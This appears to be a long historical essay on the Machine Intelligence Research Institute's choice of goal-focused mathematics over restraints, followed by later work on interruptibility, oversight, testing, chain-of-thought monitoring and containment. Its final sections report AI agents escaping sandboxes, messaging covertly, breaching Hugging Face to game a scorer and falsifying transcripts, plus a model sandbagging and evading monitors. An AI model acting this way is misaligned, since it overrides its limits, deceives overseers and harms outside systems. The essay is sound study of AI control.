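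Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI might destroy humanity, but he doubted the institute's team. He saw few "impressive" achievements, such as patents, commercial inventions or publications outside philosophy. The previous June, GiveWell (2010) had similarly concluded that AI risk deserved serious discussion but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors. The staff agreed that they had to prove themselves and said they were trying to publish in traditional journals. They were warier of commercial products, because knowledge useful for building AGI might help someone build an unfriendly one. So two years before the turn to mathematics, the institute already had a reason to look for safe work that outsiders would respect.

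### A donor who wanted tripwires

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, wanted it to develop safety tools. He had learned about Friendly AI from the institute and put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, but his example of useful research was a restraint. In a phone call that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up, he described a "tripwire", an automatic mechanism that an AGI doesn't notice and that shuts it down if it behaves unexpectedly.

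He also thought the institute had enough money for its existing work, and that extra funding should go into a wider search for answers. The strategic plan from that August included nothing like a tripwire. One donor's wish is limited evidence, but the staff had told Karnofsky that Tallinn and Thiel were probably their two most notable supporters. At least one donor would have been sympathetic to a proposal to study tripwires.

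Karnofsky doubted that anybody could build useful tools before capable systems existed, and compared the attempt to designing Facebook before people used the internet. He applied this objection to Friendly AI theory as much as to tripwires. It is a reason to delay both, so it doesn't help explain why the institute chose one over the other.

### Tool AI

In the emails that followed, Karnofsky described a kind of AI that he thought the institute had overlooked. It would work like Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driving to the user. He wrote out the steps as a short program:

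1. The AI turns the user's request into a utility function.
2. For each possible action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. It scores the predicted outcomes and keeps the action with the highest score.
4. It displays that action and its expected consequences, and then stops.

In symbols, the program looks for the action *a* that gives the highest value of

U(f(a, D))

where D is the data, f is the prediction function and U expresses the request. An agent would go on to carry out the action. Karnofsky thought his version would be safe in the hands of a user who had good intentions and let other people check him. He worried more about a greedy user, who would have no interest in research on friendliness.

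Tallinn replied that such a tool is very close to being an agent, because anyone could connect a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries that action out. He imagined a program that queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. The tool is therefore safe only as long as nobody adds a few lines of code. This is a serious objection, but it concerns what people might do with the tool, so it supports controlling who may connect what to it at least as much as it supports research on goals.

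Karnofsky made the criticism public in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). A LessWrong post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces his complaint that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between tools and agents. He also distinguished a tool from an Oracle, which is usually pictured as an unfriendly AI kept in a box by force. A tool would have no goal of escaping, so it would need neither humane values nor strong walls. It therefore fell outside the choice between goals and restraints that the doctrine assumes.

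After reading a draft of the critique, Muehlhauser agreed that its complaints were either correct or, as with tool AI, wrong but never clearly answered in writing. The institute had set aside a fairly obvious alternative without publishing its argument, which suggests that people there treated the need for good goals partly as a shared assumption. Yudkowsky then answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he renamed the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The word "planning" matters because he thought any program that can make powerful plans already contains the dangerous part of an agent.

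### Why the leaders chose mathematics

MIRI's leaders turned to mathematics in 2013 in good part because of what money could buy and what academics would notice. MIRI explained that good research on strategy was hard to buy, since few people knew enough to do it and most of them had not written up their analysis. Such research also rests on assumptions about AI that many academics do not share, while a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. As evidence, the leaders cited Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, who had commented on one of their drafts within hours. Workshops cost only about $5,000 each and let MIRI learn how to produce results before it hired anyone.

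Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, gave more reasons in online discussions that year. He said technical work brought prestige, which helped with outreach and recruitment, and attracted exceptionally clever young people, some of whom would later turn to strategy. He also expected the attempt to build a Friendly AI to teach him things that nobody could learn without trying, such as how hard the problem was, and whether developers could add friendliness to an existing AGI or had to design for it from the beginning. He therefore still regarded one of the main assumptions behind the institute's approach as an open question.

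Muehlhauser's example of a clever recruit was Paul Christiano, a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano became interested in the field because he enjoyed the problem of cryptographic boxes, which would use encryption to confine a running AI. He then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman and became, in Muehlhauser's opinion, a good strategist. His story supports the claim that technical problems attract talent, but the problem that attracted him was about containment. The wish to recruit mathematicians therefore cannot explain why the institute offered them no containment problems.

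Yudkowsky supported the same programme for a different reason. He told the critics he met in October 2013 that he had never had much hope of giving some random AGI project results decades later that would make its AI safe. He said the developers would have to work with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, doubted that the institute would build most of a Friendly AI itself, and wanted research to be available to whoever came close to building one. So the doctrine seems to have mattered more to Yudkowsky than to Muehlhauser, whose reasons for supporting the programme were practical.

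#### A partly secret agenda

The public lists of problems are incomplete. Muehlhauser (2012) wrote in *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* that much of the technical agenda should stay secret, just as one might want to conceal the DNA of an artificial supervirus. The problems he named as safe to publish included improving Solomonoff's model of learning, inferring a utility function from realistic models of how people decide, and building economic models of self-improving systems. He estimated that a document describing them would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other contributors.

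The secrecy makes the public record a poorer guide to what the staff thought about in private. But secrecy is a weak explanation for the lack of work on restraints. The institute was afraid of helping people build AGI, and a better way to contain an AI helps with that much less than a better theory of learning does. If fear of publishing had shaped the public agenda, containment should have had a larger place in it.

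A critic in one of the 2013 discussions wanted research on what to do if people had to use an AI that was not quite friendly to prevent something worse. Muehlhauser answered that this wasn't the institute's focus, although Shulman had spent a lot of time on it. Muehlhauser added that he was happy for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to work on it too. This is some of the best evidence that the leaders deliberately left work on imperfect AIs to other people.

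### The argument of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt (a Stanford graduate student in computer science) and Dario Amodei (a Stanford postdoctoral biophysicist who later co-founded Anthropic). All the participants approved the list of 12 disagreements that MIRI (2014) published. Open Philanthropy's edited transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), shows in detail why Yudkowsky put little trust in testing and supervision.

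Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust, and that the institute's logical methods were unlikely to work for human-level AI. Yudkowsky had no quarrel with statistics as such. After 1,000 successful trials under identical conditions, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of failure after *n* successes at

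1 / (n + 2)

which is 1 in 1,002 here. But the formula assumes that the next trial is like the earlier ones. Yudkowsky argued that an AI's first act as a superintelligence would differ from anything it had done in a simulation, because it would have new powers and might have rewritten itself. Muehlhauser still wanted testing to be part of the work, alongside proofs and backup hardware, as it is for a robot that engineers send to Mars.

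Amodei proposed supervising an AI by having it explain its plan step by step while people told it whether each step made sense. To limit manipulation, he suggested that its designers could make it store as little as possible between sessions, or allow only a certain number of rounds before they changed the design. Yudkowsky replied that wiping the memory would not help, since whatever led the AI to manipulate people the first time would lead it to do so again. He added that manipulation is hard to define and useful for almost any goal. Muehlhauser thought people would need something like Coherent Extrapolated Volition just to define manipulation.

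That last point fills a gap in the founding texts' argument. If nobody can specify a safe form of supervision without first solving much of the problem of values, then work on goals has to come first, even for people who want restraints. This is a good argument against relying on supervisors who would have to judge whether an AI was manipulating them. But Amodei thought the danger lies in an AI that includes people's reactions in its plans, and that designers might be able to exclude those reactions without defining manipulation. In 2017, Armstrong and a colleague developed a similar idea into a proposal for a counterfactual Oracle, an AI that answers as if nobody will read its answers.

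The five also argued about reading an AI's internal state. Yudkowsky imagined people asking a planning AI for code that would help to cure malaria. The code also contains the seed of a small AI, because that is another route to the same result. The planner does not hide this, but its explanation is too hard to follow, and people run the code anyway. Amodei objected that the tools for reading the plan would have to be very bad to miss the difference between making a protein and making an AI. Yudkowsky answered that the planner might give the extra part an unclear label, such as "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Neither had any evidence about how well such tools could work, so their disagreement was a reason to build some and test them.

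In the discussion, Yudkowsky said that an AI with no goals at all might take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI, because its programmers would have to work without help from an AI that had goals. Amodei said this was new to him. The objection depends on a race in which somebody else finishes a more dangerous design first, and has little to do with whether restraints hold. Karnofsky wanted to postpone the hardest problems until researchers had a laboratory where they could "poke your AI". Yudkowsky feared that there might not be enough time by then.

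None of the three critics asked for a programme on containment. They mainly wanted the institute to rely more on statistics, on better tools in the future and on ordinary academics. In a follow-up conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt said that when the institute approached other researchers, cultural distance was perhaps a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the arguments. He would start from badly engineered software and society's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a piece like that, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited about it. A research programme that started from software errors would probably have led more naturally to testing and monitoring.

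### The review of 2016

Outsiders examined the institute's mathematics most closely in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give it. The institute chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff, as the funder had asked. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about systems that reason about themselves. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) shared the review of the four written papers, with help from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who worked for the funder and had earlier designed the agent that learns its values, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy published reviews of the three papers that were already public.

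Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on proofs in HOL4, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

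The funder considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but decided on a single $500,000 grant. It wanted to hedge against its own misjudgement and to recognise the institute's early work explaining the problem of aligning AI with human values. It also hoped the new machine learning agenda might go better.

The review is limited as evidence for two reasons. The institute had predicted that reviewers would not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the work was good. The panel was also not wholly independent, because Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against the institute's approach three years earlier, and so had Karnofsky, who helped make the decision. On the other hand, Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers and still did not persuade the others. He had thought about these subjects the longest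 and had worked with the institute.

Open Philanthropy also noted in its review that the institute's staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning, apart from one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor. Staff without that experience would have found it hard to run experiments on monitoring or testing, whatever they believed. But the institute's leaders had chosen to recruit mathematicians.

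### Dewey's assessment and the institute's answer

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of the research on reliable agents, the largest part of the 2014 agenda. He thought the best case for it was that developers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even small ones could be disastrous. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying, but he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal AI had helped anyone design or repair a real one.

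He roughly estimated a 25% chance that the research would apply to early advanced AI. Allowing for its lack of supporters among AI researchers, he thought a mature version had about a 20% chance of helping significantly if people did little other safety research. He was also about 75% confident that other research was more promising, which reduced his estimate to about 10%. That was high enough for him to want some of the work to continue, and he thought the institute was about the right size for it.

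Dewey preferred to train AIs to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. He also wanted them to recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously and check with people. This approach includes some supervision, but most of the safety would still come from how the AI reasons. He reported that the institute's ideas about value specification and corrigibility had won strong support from a few prominent researchers, including Stuart Russell, while its work on reliable agents had not. The reviewers therefore objected mostly to one mathematical route to a well-motivated AI, and they did not ask the institute to stop working on goals.

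Soares replied that some design decisions look small early on but cause trouble for decades. His example was the programming language C, which marks the end of text with a special character instead of recording its length. That choice, made in the early 1970s, is still a major source of security holes. He did not expect an AI to need a proof that it was free of errors. He thought a careful team that failed would most likely either be unable to build an AGI at all or see clearly that its system was misaligned but not know how to fix it. In the second case, the team would have to notice the fault, so monitoring and testing look more valuable than their place in the institute's agenda suggests.

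Opinion at Open Philanthropy later moved in the institute's favour. A sceptic lost a $1,000 bet with Shulman that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of the research would be no more favourable than the last.

### What the institute did with more money

The institute's income and staff grew considerably between 2011 and 2017, so its spending is a test of whether a lack of money had kept it from working on restraints.

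| Period | Money | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | a fundraising drive that matched gifts up to $100,000 | – |
| 2009 | receipts of $631,794 | – |
| Early 2011 | spending of about $500,000 a year | a few research fellows and visitors |
| End of 2013 | – | one full-time researcher among five employees |
| 2014 | budget of $950,000 | – |
| 2015 | spending of $1.65 million | – |
| 2016 | budget of about $1.75 million | seven staff and seven contractors |
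| 2017 | planned budget of $2–2.2 million | – |

Spending rose about three and a half times between early 2011 and 2016, and the institute spent much of the increase on more researchers to do the kind of work it already did. Soares told Open Philanthropy that $3–4 million a year would let him pay nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. He would put any money beyond that, ideally $5 million, into prizes for open questions in AI safety. Some of those prizes could have gone to work on containment. But if the leaders had wanted to study containment all along and lacked only the money, they would probably have started by 2016.

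### The changes of 2018 and 2024

From 2017 the institute put most of its effort into new, engineering-heavy research directions, which it described publicly in 2018. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky was hopeful enough about it to keep it as their main work. They then spent two years looking for better plans and debating with other researchers. The institute also helped set up a shared office for other safety groups, including Redwood Research, and recommended Redwood to engineers who did not fit the institute's own unusual programme.

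In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. The institute's leaders thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time, and the public response to ChatGPT and to warnings about AI had been better than the leaders expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of the institute's researchers had expected AGI in less than ten years. The leaders now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people or, failing that, to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project. One colleague disagreed and wanted to continue substantial research, with more experiments and work on safety standards.

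In 2001 Yudkowsky had rejected a ban on building such machines, but by 2024 the institute was asking for restraints on developers, though not on the machines themselves. Its leaders still thought that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be fatal, but they had changed their estimate of how long it would take to learn to give it the right ones. Together, that belief and the new estimate led them to lobby governments.

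### The explanations compared

The table compares each explanation with the testimony and the budgets. The leaders' own statements suggest two of these explanations, the wish for academic standing and the need for secrecy.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The goals-not-restraints doctrine | In 2011 the staff said they studied decision theory so that a self-modifying AI would keep its goal. In 2013 Muehlhauser doubted that people could define manipulation without something like a theory of human values. | Tallinn shared the institute's fears and asked for tripwires. Muehlhauser's reasons for choosing mathematics were mostly practical. The institute changed course several times while the belief stayed much the same. |
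| Available talent and taste | The leaders recruited mathematicians, and almost none of the staff had worked on machine learning. | Christiano, one of the strongest mathematicians in the institute's circle, came to the field through AI boxes. |
| Academic attention and standing | The leaders gave this reason themselves, and Karnofsky had asked them in 2011 for impressive achievements. | Prominent AI researchers showed more interest in value specification and corrigibility than in reliable agents. |
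| Lack of money | Workshops at about $5,000 each suited a small budget. | In 2011 the staff had no immediate plans for extra money. Spending had more than tripled by 2016, without a programme on containment. |
| No capable systems to test | Karnofsky expected much better tools later, and the institute did move towards engineering in 2017. | Friendly AI theory suffered from the same lack, and the institute pursued it anyway. |
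| Belief in a sudden jump | Yudkowsky feared that there might be too little time once better tools existed. | He also objected to supervision because an AI might manipulate people or be too hard to understand, however slowly it improved. |
| Others were doing the work | Muehlhauser was happy to leave research on imperfectly friendly AI partly to Oxford. | Muehlhauser said the institute took up technical work because nobody else would, and few people were studying containment either. |
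| Secrecy | Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that much of the agenda should stay secret, so the public lists are incomplete. | Research on containment gives little help to anyone who wants to build AGI, so it was among the safer subjects to publish. |

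## Who took up monitoring, testing and containment after 2016

The institute's plans up to 2016 left five kinds of work mostly undone. Other people took up all five during the next decade, usually at AI companies or at new bodies that test the companies' models.

| Work | First sustained programme | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning systems that accept interruption | from 2016 | Google DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
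| Oversight of work that people cannot easily check | from 2016 | researchers at Google and OpenAI |
| Tests for dangerous behaviour | from 2022 | the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, now METR |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | from about 2024 | OpenAI |
| Secure test environments | company-wide programmes from 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Anthropic and OpenAI ran many of their tests in isolated environments before 2026, but they did not move large numbers of staff from other work to strengthen those environments until that year.

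### Machines that accept interruption

The 2015 paper on corrigibility dealt with an agent that plans using a utility function its designers wrote. By then, many AI researchers were building programs that learn by trial and error, and interrupting such a program may change what it learns. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed utility indifference, took up this problem in "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016).

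"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but when it rains a person stops the robot and carries it indoors. Suppose a fetched box earns 10 points, sorting earns 6, and the person interrupts half of the trips outside. If interrupted trips earn nothing, trips average 5 points, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody intended to teach it that.

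Whether it does depends on how it learns. Two standard methods keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of what the robot will earn if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. Leaving aside the discount for later rewards, they correct the estimate after each step towards one of these values:

- Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) among the actions available next
- Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′) for the action that the robot actually takes next

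Here r is the reward for the step, and s′ is the situation it leads to. A robot that uses Q-learning gives going outside a value of 10, because the best next action there is to fetch a box, even if the person often prevents it. A robot that uses Sarsa gives going outside a value of 5. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is already safe to interrupt in this sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safe too.

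This result is modest because it holds only in the long run and for programs that only adjust their estimates from experience. A program that can plan might work out that being stopped will keep it from finishing its task, a problem the corrigibility paper had left unsolved.

The most visible work on interruption in 2026 was on off switches. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, under 9 November. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that Control Room can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built the control into the systems that run its models, so that individual experiments don't need their own off switches. It works without a model's consent, but only if the model can't reach those systems. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of its research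 clusters that July, so this condition can't be taken for granted.

### Overseeing work that people cannot easily check

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also appeared in 2016. Its six authors included Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, the four technical advisers who assessed the institute's mathematics for Open Philanthropy that year. The paper described five ways a learning system could cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase to cross the room faster, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any.

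"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists scalable oversight as one of its five problems. In its example of a cleaning robot, the owner can't inspect every room in detail, so the robot has to learn what she would think of its work from a few careful checks and many imperfect signals that are easy to collect.

Most of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still concerns what a machine learns to pursue. It differs from the institute's work mainly in its choice of problems, which people could study on existing learning programs. None of its five problems is containment, but it does suggest tripwires, which are weak points that designers deliberately leave in a system and watch, so that they can stop a program that tries to exploit one. Jaan Tallinn had asked the institute for something similar in 2011.

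Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind followed this up in 2017 by training a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a scoring rule for backflips. A person compared pairs of short clips about 900 times, and the program learned a reward function from the choices. Developers later adapted the method to language models. It works less well when the result is too long or difficult for people to judge.

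In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a remedy in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a human judge. In their first experiment the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without a debate, and 88.9% of the time when two opponents chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. This is encouraging for small, clear questions, but the experiment couldn't test whether a person could judge a debate between programs much cleverer than herself.

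Anthropic still had this problem in 2026. The company trains its models in thousands of practice environments, some of which reward cheating by mistake. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by that spring its staff were producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them. People had to judge each environment that the automated review flagged, and they sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use.

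### Tests for dangerous behaviour

Testing became a profession of its own after 2022. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in 2021, and Beth Barnes set up a team there to test whether language models could do dangerous things without human help. The team examined GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023 and found that it could not yet effectively acquire resources and copy itself. Later that year the team became a separate organisation, METR.

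The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States created a counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists both as outside evaluators of the company's models. They also test the safeguards around models, and in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credited them with materially improving the security of its systems.

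Some companies tied their plans to such tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all of them called for tests during training, before release and after release. The policies also set conditions for halting development if the company could not control the risks. Those conditions restrain the developer, who would otherwise decide case by case, under commercial pressure, whether to halt.

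The tests had gaps, as Soares and Fallenstein had warned in 2014. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described new kinds of failure in a model that works on tasks for a long time. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, which emerged only when its own employees used the model. Because somebody was still watching the model after it had passed those tests, OpenAI was able to pause access, write new tests based on the failures and add monitoring of whole sessions before it restored limited use.

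### Where the people and the money came from

Several of these programmes grew out of the community around the institute, though few of their leaders had worked there. Christiano led research on oversight at OpenAI, then founded the centre where METR began, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute. Irving, who worked with him on debate, became chief scientist of the British government's equivalent. Amodei, who had criticised Yudkowsky in 2013, co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

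The donors overlapped too. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, 60 times its grant to the institute the year before. OpenAI had a broad research programme, so the full grant is not a measure of spending on safety, let alone on restraints.

The investigators METR sent to OpenAI in August 2026, after a serious incident, still came partly from this network. Ajeya Cotra had spent years at Open Philanthropy, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, to which the institute had once referred engineers. Redwood and others have also studied how to get useful work from a model while assuming that its motives may be bad.

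The people who built these programmes mostly shared the institute's fear of advanced AI, and several had been among its sharpest critics. They also entered the field when there were systems to test. Governments and companies then supplied far more money than the older donors had, so it is hard to say how much of the work happened because of this community and how much because capable models had arrived.

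### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone reading these steps may find a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. The less resource-intensive version of Yudkowsky's 2001 flight recorder would have relied on similar summaries, but he had no system that could write them.

OpenAI began releasing models trained to reason in this way in late 2024 and soon used other models to monitor their reasoning. In March 2025 its researchers reported that when they penalised a model for stating in its reasoning that it meant to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In a paper from the middle of that year, according to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers and their co-authors called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

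Developers can accidentally break chain-of-thought monitoring. Anthropic's staff work hard to avoid rewarding or penalising the chain of thought, but the company found that configuration errors had caused this in a fraction of its training runs. OpenAI has since recommended that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning at all, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

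Monitoring has grown quickly. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring all workloads in which a model is connected to tools. By the autumn it was monitoring all reinforcement learning and all evaluations of its most advanced models, as well as its employees' use of its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. One set of monitors looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then read its reasoning and actions, and alert a person if necessary. This increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

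But the written reasoning was becoming less informative at the same time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

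Most of these results came from tests in which people had asked for evasion. In its other tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. It saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Still, the company concluded that it would need ways to examine a model's goals beyond reading its chain of thought.

Astra's design also worried people outside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same part of the network repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might go further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

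### The incidents of 2026

The largest known failure of a test environment began at OpenAI in May 2026. The company was training models for internal research and had cut many of them off from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to use a shared software package service to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

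An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the next stage did not understand its significance. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and tests of the models' hacking ability resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

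METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

The agents were trying to pass a test that included some impossible tasks, and those given one looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR found that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's records, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. That made an unsolved task nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents already had answers that would have passed, but they continued because they wrongly believed the scorer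 would also check how they had obtained them.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One hesitated over using Hugging Face's systems without permission, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

METR's investigation also showed how hard oversight is at this scale. Its three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and spent six days on OpenAI's premises, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that concern about discouraging future cooperation had affected some of its judgements.

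On 30 July Anthropic reported three simpler incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but an outside evaluator had left one open by mistake. On 4 August the British institute reported a separate case in which testers had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions. Two of the bodies supposed to find dangerous behaviour had thus let some of it reach other people's computers. This supports the point in Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy's 2016 paper that testing depends on containment.

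METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and let outsiders lead or review the investigation of the worst ones.

### What the companies changed

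OpenAI responded by stopping much of its research until it could move the work to safer environments. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company was training its most advanced models without live internet access and using its strongest models to look for ways out. The new defences include tripwires, which Tallinn had asked for fifteen years earlier.

Another escape occurred on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Under the new arrangements, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

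In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large training run. Its guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, had already proposed that AI developers do the same.

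The comparison with other industries is still somewhat generous. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be hard, because new abilities emerge as models grow. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) drew on the history of safety cases in those industries to rethink how AI developers should use them.

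Anthropic concluded that it had relied mostly on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run, and it asked outside testers to confirm that the environment is sealed and that each task can be solved. The testers should also tell the model what it may and may not do.

### Two readings of the failures

These events can support the view that restraints were weak because few people had worked on them. OpenAI had monitors in July, but they weren't running on these tests. When the company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that the company had missed several earlier signs.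 Better routines could have prevented much of the damage even if the agents' goals had been no better.

The replay makes the monitors look somewhat better than they are, because OpenAI had studied the incident before it ran the test and used hindsight to improve at least some of its tools. The alert of 20 September is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance what that model would do.

Someone who believes that safety must come from goals, not restraints, can read the same record as confirmation. OpenAI had tested the July sandbox, but the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about, as Soares and Fallenstein had feared when they wrote about the circuit that became a radio. OpenAI still looks first to the model's own motivation to address misbehaviour, calling alignment "the primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. Anthropic likewise pointed out that containment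 and monitoring can catch a dangerous action but don't address why the model took it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report, OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

An experiment at Anthropic gives the second reading its clearest support. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that reward cheating, then put it in simulations that drew on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several public models, did nothing comparable in the same simulations. The restraints were the same each time, so the difference came from what training had taught the model to pursue. OpenAI's replay instead kept the agents' behaviour fixed and changed the monitoring. Both changes made a large difference, which counts against the view that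 only one of them matters.

OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This result is hard to credit to either goals or restraints, because the instructions come from outside the model but work only if the model is inclined to follow them.

A simple calculation shows why developers want both. Let m be the chance that a run tries to break the rules, b the chance that the box then fails, and d the chance that the monitors miss it. If these chances are independent, the expected number of unnoticed escapes in N runs is

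N × m × b × d

If m and b are 1% and d is 10%, then 10,000 runs produce on average 100 attempts, one escape and 0.1 unnoticed escapes. Halving any of the three chances halves the number of unnoticed escapes, so a developer should work on whichever is easiest to reduce.

The assumption of independence failed for the July agents. Once one of them had found a way out, it told the others, so 100 attempts could lead to nearly 100 escapes. A more capable model may also raise b and d together, because the skill it uses to escape containment also helps it hide what it is doing. The doctrine was always about such models, and the agents of 2026 are weak evidence about a superintelligence. They were good at finding security flaws, but they left a long written record of their plans and wasted days on a check that did not exist. Astra's greater ability to evade its monitors is more relevant, since the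 doctrine implies that monitoring will get harder as models improve.

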